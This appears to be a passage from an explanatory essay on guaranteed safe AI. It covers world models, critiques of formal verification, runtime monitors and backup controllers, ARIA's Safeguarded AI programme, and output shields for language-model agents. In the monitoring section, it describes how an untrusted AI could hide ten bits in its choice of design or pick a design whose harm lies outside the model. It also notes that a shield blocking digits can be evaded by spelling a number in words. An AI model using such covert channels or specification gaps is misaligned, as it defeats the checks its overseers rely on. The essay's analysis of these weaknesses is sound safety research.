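Their eight example applications differ enormously in what the world model would have to contain. Four of them show the range.

| Application | Requirement | Content of the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code into another programming language | Same behaviour, no security holes of specified kinds | Permitted inputs, abilities of an attacker |
| Self-driving car | A ranked set of driving rules, with a smaller set for the backup system | The car, other road users, road layout, weather |
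| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Reject sequences that could help to make pathogens or toxins | How molecular structure relates to disease |
| Stabilising the climate | A stable climate and healthy ecosystems | The climate's response to each intervention |

A programmer can write most of the first model in an afternoon for a small program, whereas building the last is the work of a whole scientific field. Dalrymple and colleagues say some of the examples are tractable now or soon and others are far more ambitious. They name three easier starting points: computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain listed pathogens.

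### The case against

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) opens with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's use of a formal tool, PropCheck, on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The check showed that bugs in the software would not make it fail, but it did not cover the atmosphere, the parachute or a defective transistor. Dickson cites figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the failure risk, so perfect software would have cut the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

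Dickson argues that nobody can write the rest of the model for the threats that matter most. Predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of simulated time for a single, deliberately minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need data on the body's initial state. When researchers at Google mapped about one millionth of a human brain in 2024, the result filled 1.4 petabytes. Misinformation is even harder to model because a chatbot's designer cannot know whose mind to simulate.

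Some of this criticism does not apply to the proposal. Dickson writes as if the proposal required a failure rate of zero, but Martinez Suñe points out that the specification can include probabilities of harm. A synthesiser can also refuse to make known pathogens by comparing sequences against a list, without simulating a body. But such a list does not cover new pathogens, which are a large part of what people fear from advanced AI.

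Validating the world model is also a problem. The non-learnability theorem implies that a guarantee over unlimited time needs some assumption about transitions that have not yet occurred, however many observations the designer plans to collect. An engineer can justify such an assumption about a valve from the way it is built, but it is hard to see what would justify one about a population that has just gained access to a new technology.

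### Conservative models

One of the paper's co-authors answers these critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing that the model does not have to be precise as long as it errs on the safe side. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature, and that bound may be all the proof requires. Such a model also needs much less data about initial conditions.

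The co-author applies this to viruses. One would check every protein the virus encodes against every protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, rather than simulate a body. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, because conservative models usually rule out some useful options.

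This calculation is far smaller than Dickson's but still very hard. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that biological proposals of this kind require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", including quantum chemistry on molecules whose function nobody knows. The check also covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, which is using a gene-editing tool to insert a sequence directly into a cell's DNA. A model that omits a route is not conservative about that route, even if it is cautious about the others.

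It is hard to find a limit on human behaviour that is both true and useful. Suppose a self-driving car must never be moving while a person is in its path, and it brakes at 5 m/s². A pedestrian standing half a metre from the path can step into it at 1.5 m/s, so the car has a third of a second to stop. If the model allows the pedestrian to step out at any moment, the car can pass at no more than about 1.7 m/s, or 6 km/h, even ignoring its reaction time. The model is sound, but the car would be too slow to be practical. To let it drive faster, the designer has to assume that pedestrians rarely step out without warning. Someone has to measure how often they do, and the rate may change once people get used to cars that stop for them.

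In a comment on the co-author's reply, one reader asks what a sound overapproximation of human psychology would look like, or a specification that an AI system must not exploit it. The question is fair, and persuasion has no obvious limit comparable to a top walking speed. The co-author partly concedes the point, saying that the approach suits domains with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but is not promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do.

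### Monitoring and fallback

Dalrymple and colleagues and the co-author both want a second line of defence. A monitor compares incoming observations with the model's predictions, and a simpler, more cautious backup controller takes over if they disagree. In one version, the verifier only checks that the backup controller could still rescue the system, as the Gaussian-process shield does, but it looks about two steps ahead. Developers can also approve a system for a limited period and verify it again before the next one, which reduces n in the error bound.

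A safety guarantee is conditional on the model, and a monitor tests that condition. One critic of the reply, who likes monitoring, therefore goes too far in calling it "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The weakness of monitoring is that it can only react to a mismatch that has already happened. Similarly, a car that eliminates false candidate models by braking may detect the ice too late. A power station can fall back on manual operation, but no backup controller can recall a published password or a released virus.

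A proof can also hold while the AI system exploits what the model leaves out. Suppose a specification accepts 1,024 different factory designs as equally safe. An untrusted system can pass on ten bits of hidden information through its choice of design, or pick the one design with a harmful effect outside the model. The co-author proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the system can only give that answer or decline. Few engineering problems have a unique solution, so the co-author suggests limiting the amount of choice as a compromise.

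### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, the largest test of these ideas described here, which runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

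ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has since changed course. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that he stopped the competition for a team to develop specialised machine learning because general AI models were improving so quickly that he expected many of the required abilities to arrive anyway. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann reports that the £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools for modelling and proof. She also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

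Its first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now connect over the open internet. There is good precedent in an earlier American programme, whose verified components, including an operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, one of them a manned helicopter. The more ambitious part, a common language for models that mix software, physics, chance and gaps in knowledge, was still a research goal in May 2026. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also lists world models with formal guarantees as a research aim and describes them as hard to build.

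The retreat to software makes sense given the critics' arguments, but it means the programme will provide less evidence than its founders hoped about whether anyone can build an adequate model of an open environment. According to DigiconAsia, Dalrymple has warned that reliability guarantees may come too late and has called for monitoring and restrictions in the meantime.

### From proving to modelling

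AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of hard theorems. A small, trusted program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the system that found the proof. But a theorem about prime numbers doesn't describe an environment, so once the checker accepts the proof, people only need to check that the theorem states what they meant.

For engineered systems, much more is left. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to audit carefully. Dickson, a critic of the programme, predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs, but that the hardest work lay earlier, in modelling and specification. The two agree on this but disagree about how much AI can help with the earlier work. Ammann expects assistants that draft models, search for counterexamples and point out gaps, with human experts approving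 the result. Such an assistant can find a contradiction between two assumptions, or between an assumption and the data, but it can't find an effect that is missing from both the assumptions and the data.

Proving is still a bottleneck. Ammann's programme exists partly because people can't verify software as fast as AI systems now write it, and she thinks a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach. But proofs are getting easier to produce with every generation of AI models, and there has been no comparable progress in measuring how a crowd or an immune system behaves.

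An accurate model may also describe a different machine from the one in use. Dickson asks how a buyer would know that a DNA synthesiser is the one described in the proof, with no hidden circuit or manufacturing defect. The co-author proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-proof hardware, but Ammann still lists the question among the programme's open problems.

### Language-model agents

Goodall and colleagues include large language models among the systems that an MDP can describe. The description is exact for the text itself. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the next state is the text with that token added. The transition has probability 1, and the designer knows it before training.

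A shield for this MDP can enforce a rule such as "never print the account number 40718829" with certainty. An automaton tracks how many digits of the number the text has matched so far, and the shield blocks the last digit whenever the text ends with the first seven. The rule holds for any language model, however capable or hostile. Even with a perfect world model, though, the shield does not stop the language model from spelling the number out in words, because the specification covers only digits.

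Once the agent can call tools, the transition model is no longer known. The shield can read the text of a call before it goes out, but the call's effect depends on a server, a bank or a person. Suppose an agent pays invoices and may spend at most £1,000 a day. The shield adds up the payments and blocks any call that would exceed the limit. This works if every payment goes through the tool and the tool pays exactly what the call states.

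Suppose the agent has spent £600 and tries to pay another £300, but the connection breaks before the bank confirms whether the payment went through. A conservative shield counts the money as spent, bringing the total to £900, and blocks a second attempt. If the first attempt failed, an invoice stays unpaid although there was money for it. A shield that assumes the first attempt failed would permit a second, and the true total could reach £1,200. The designer can manage this uncertainty because there are only two possible outcomes and the designer has listed both.

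Most consequences of a tool call have no such list. In a discussion of Dickson's essay, a commenter who favours formal methods says that one can prove a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. The commenter then asks how one would specify that it never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. The proof would need a model of every system the program might reach, including all its bugs. A ban on all outside effects would be easy to specify but would make the agent useless.

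The same commenter thinks the reverse problem, proving that the server behaves correctly whatever requests arrive, is much more tractable. Such a proof needs no model of the agent, since it covers all possible inputs. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gives a similar answer in the same discussion. He wants to design infrastructure that people can verify, and to let untrusted AI systems submit actions or designs together with proofs for trusted systems to check.

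For software, that shifts the modelling to the system's owner, who can know all of its code, from the agent's developer, who will never know every system the agent might affect. The approach protects only the systems whose owners have done the work, and it assumes that the hardware behaves as modelled. It does not cover the person who reads the agent's messages and acts on them, because a person has no specification that anyone could verify.
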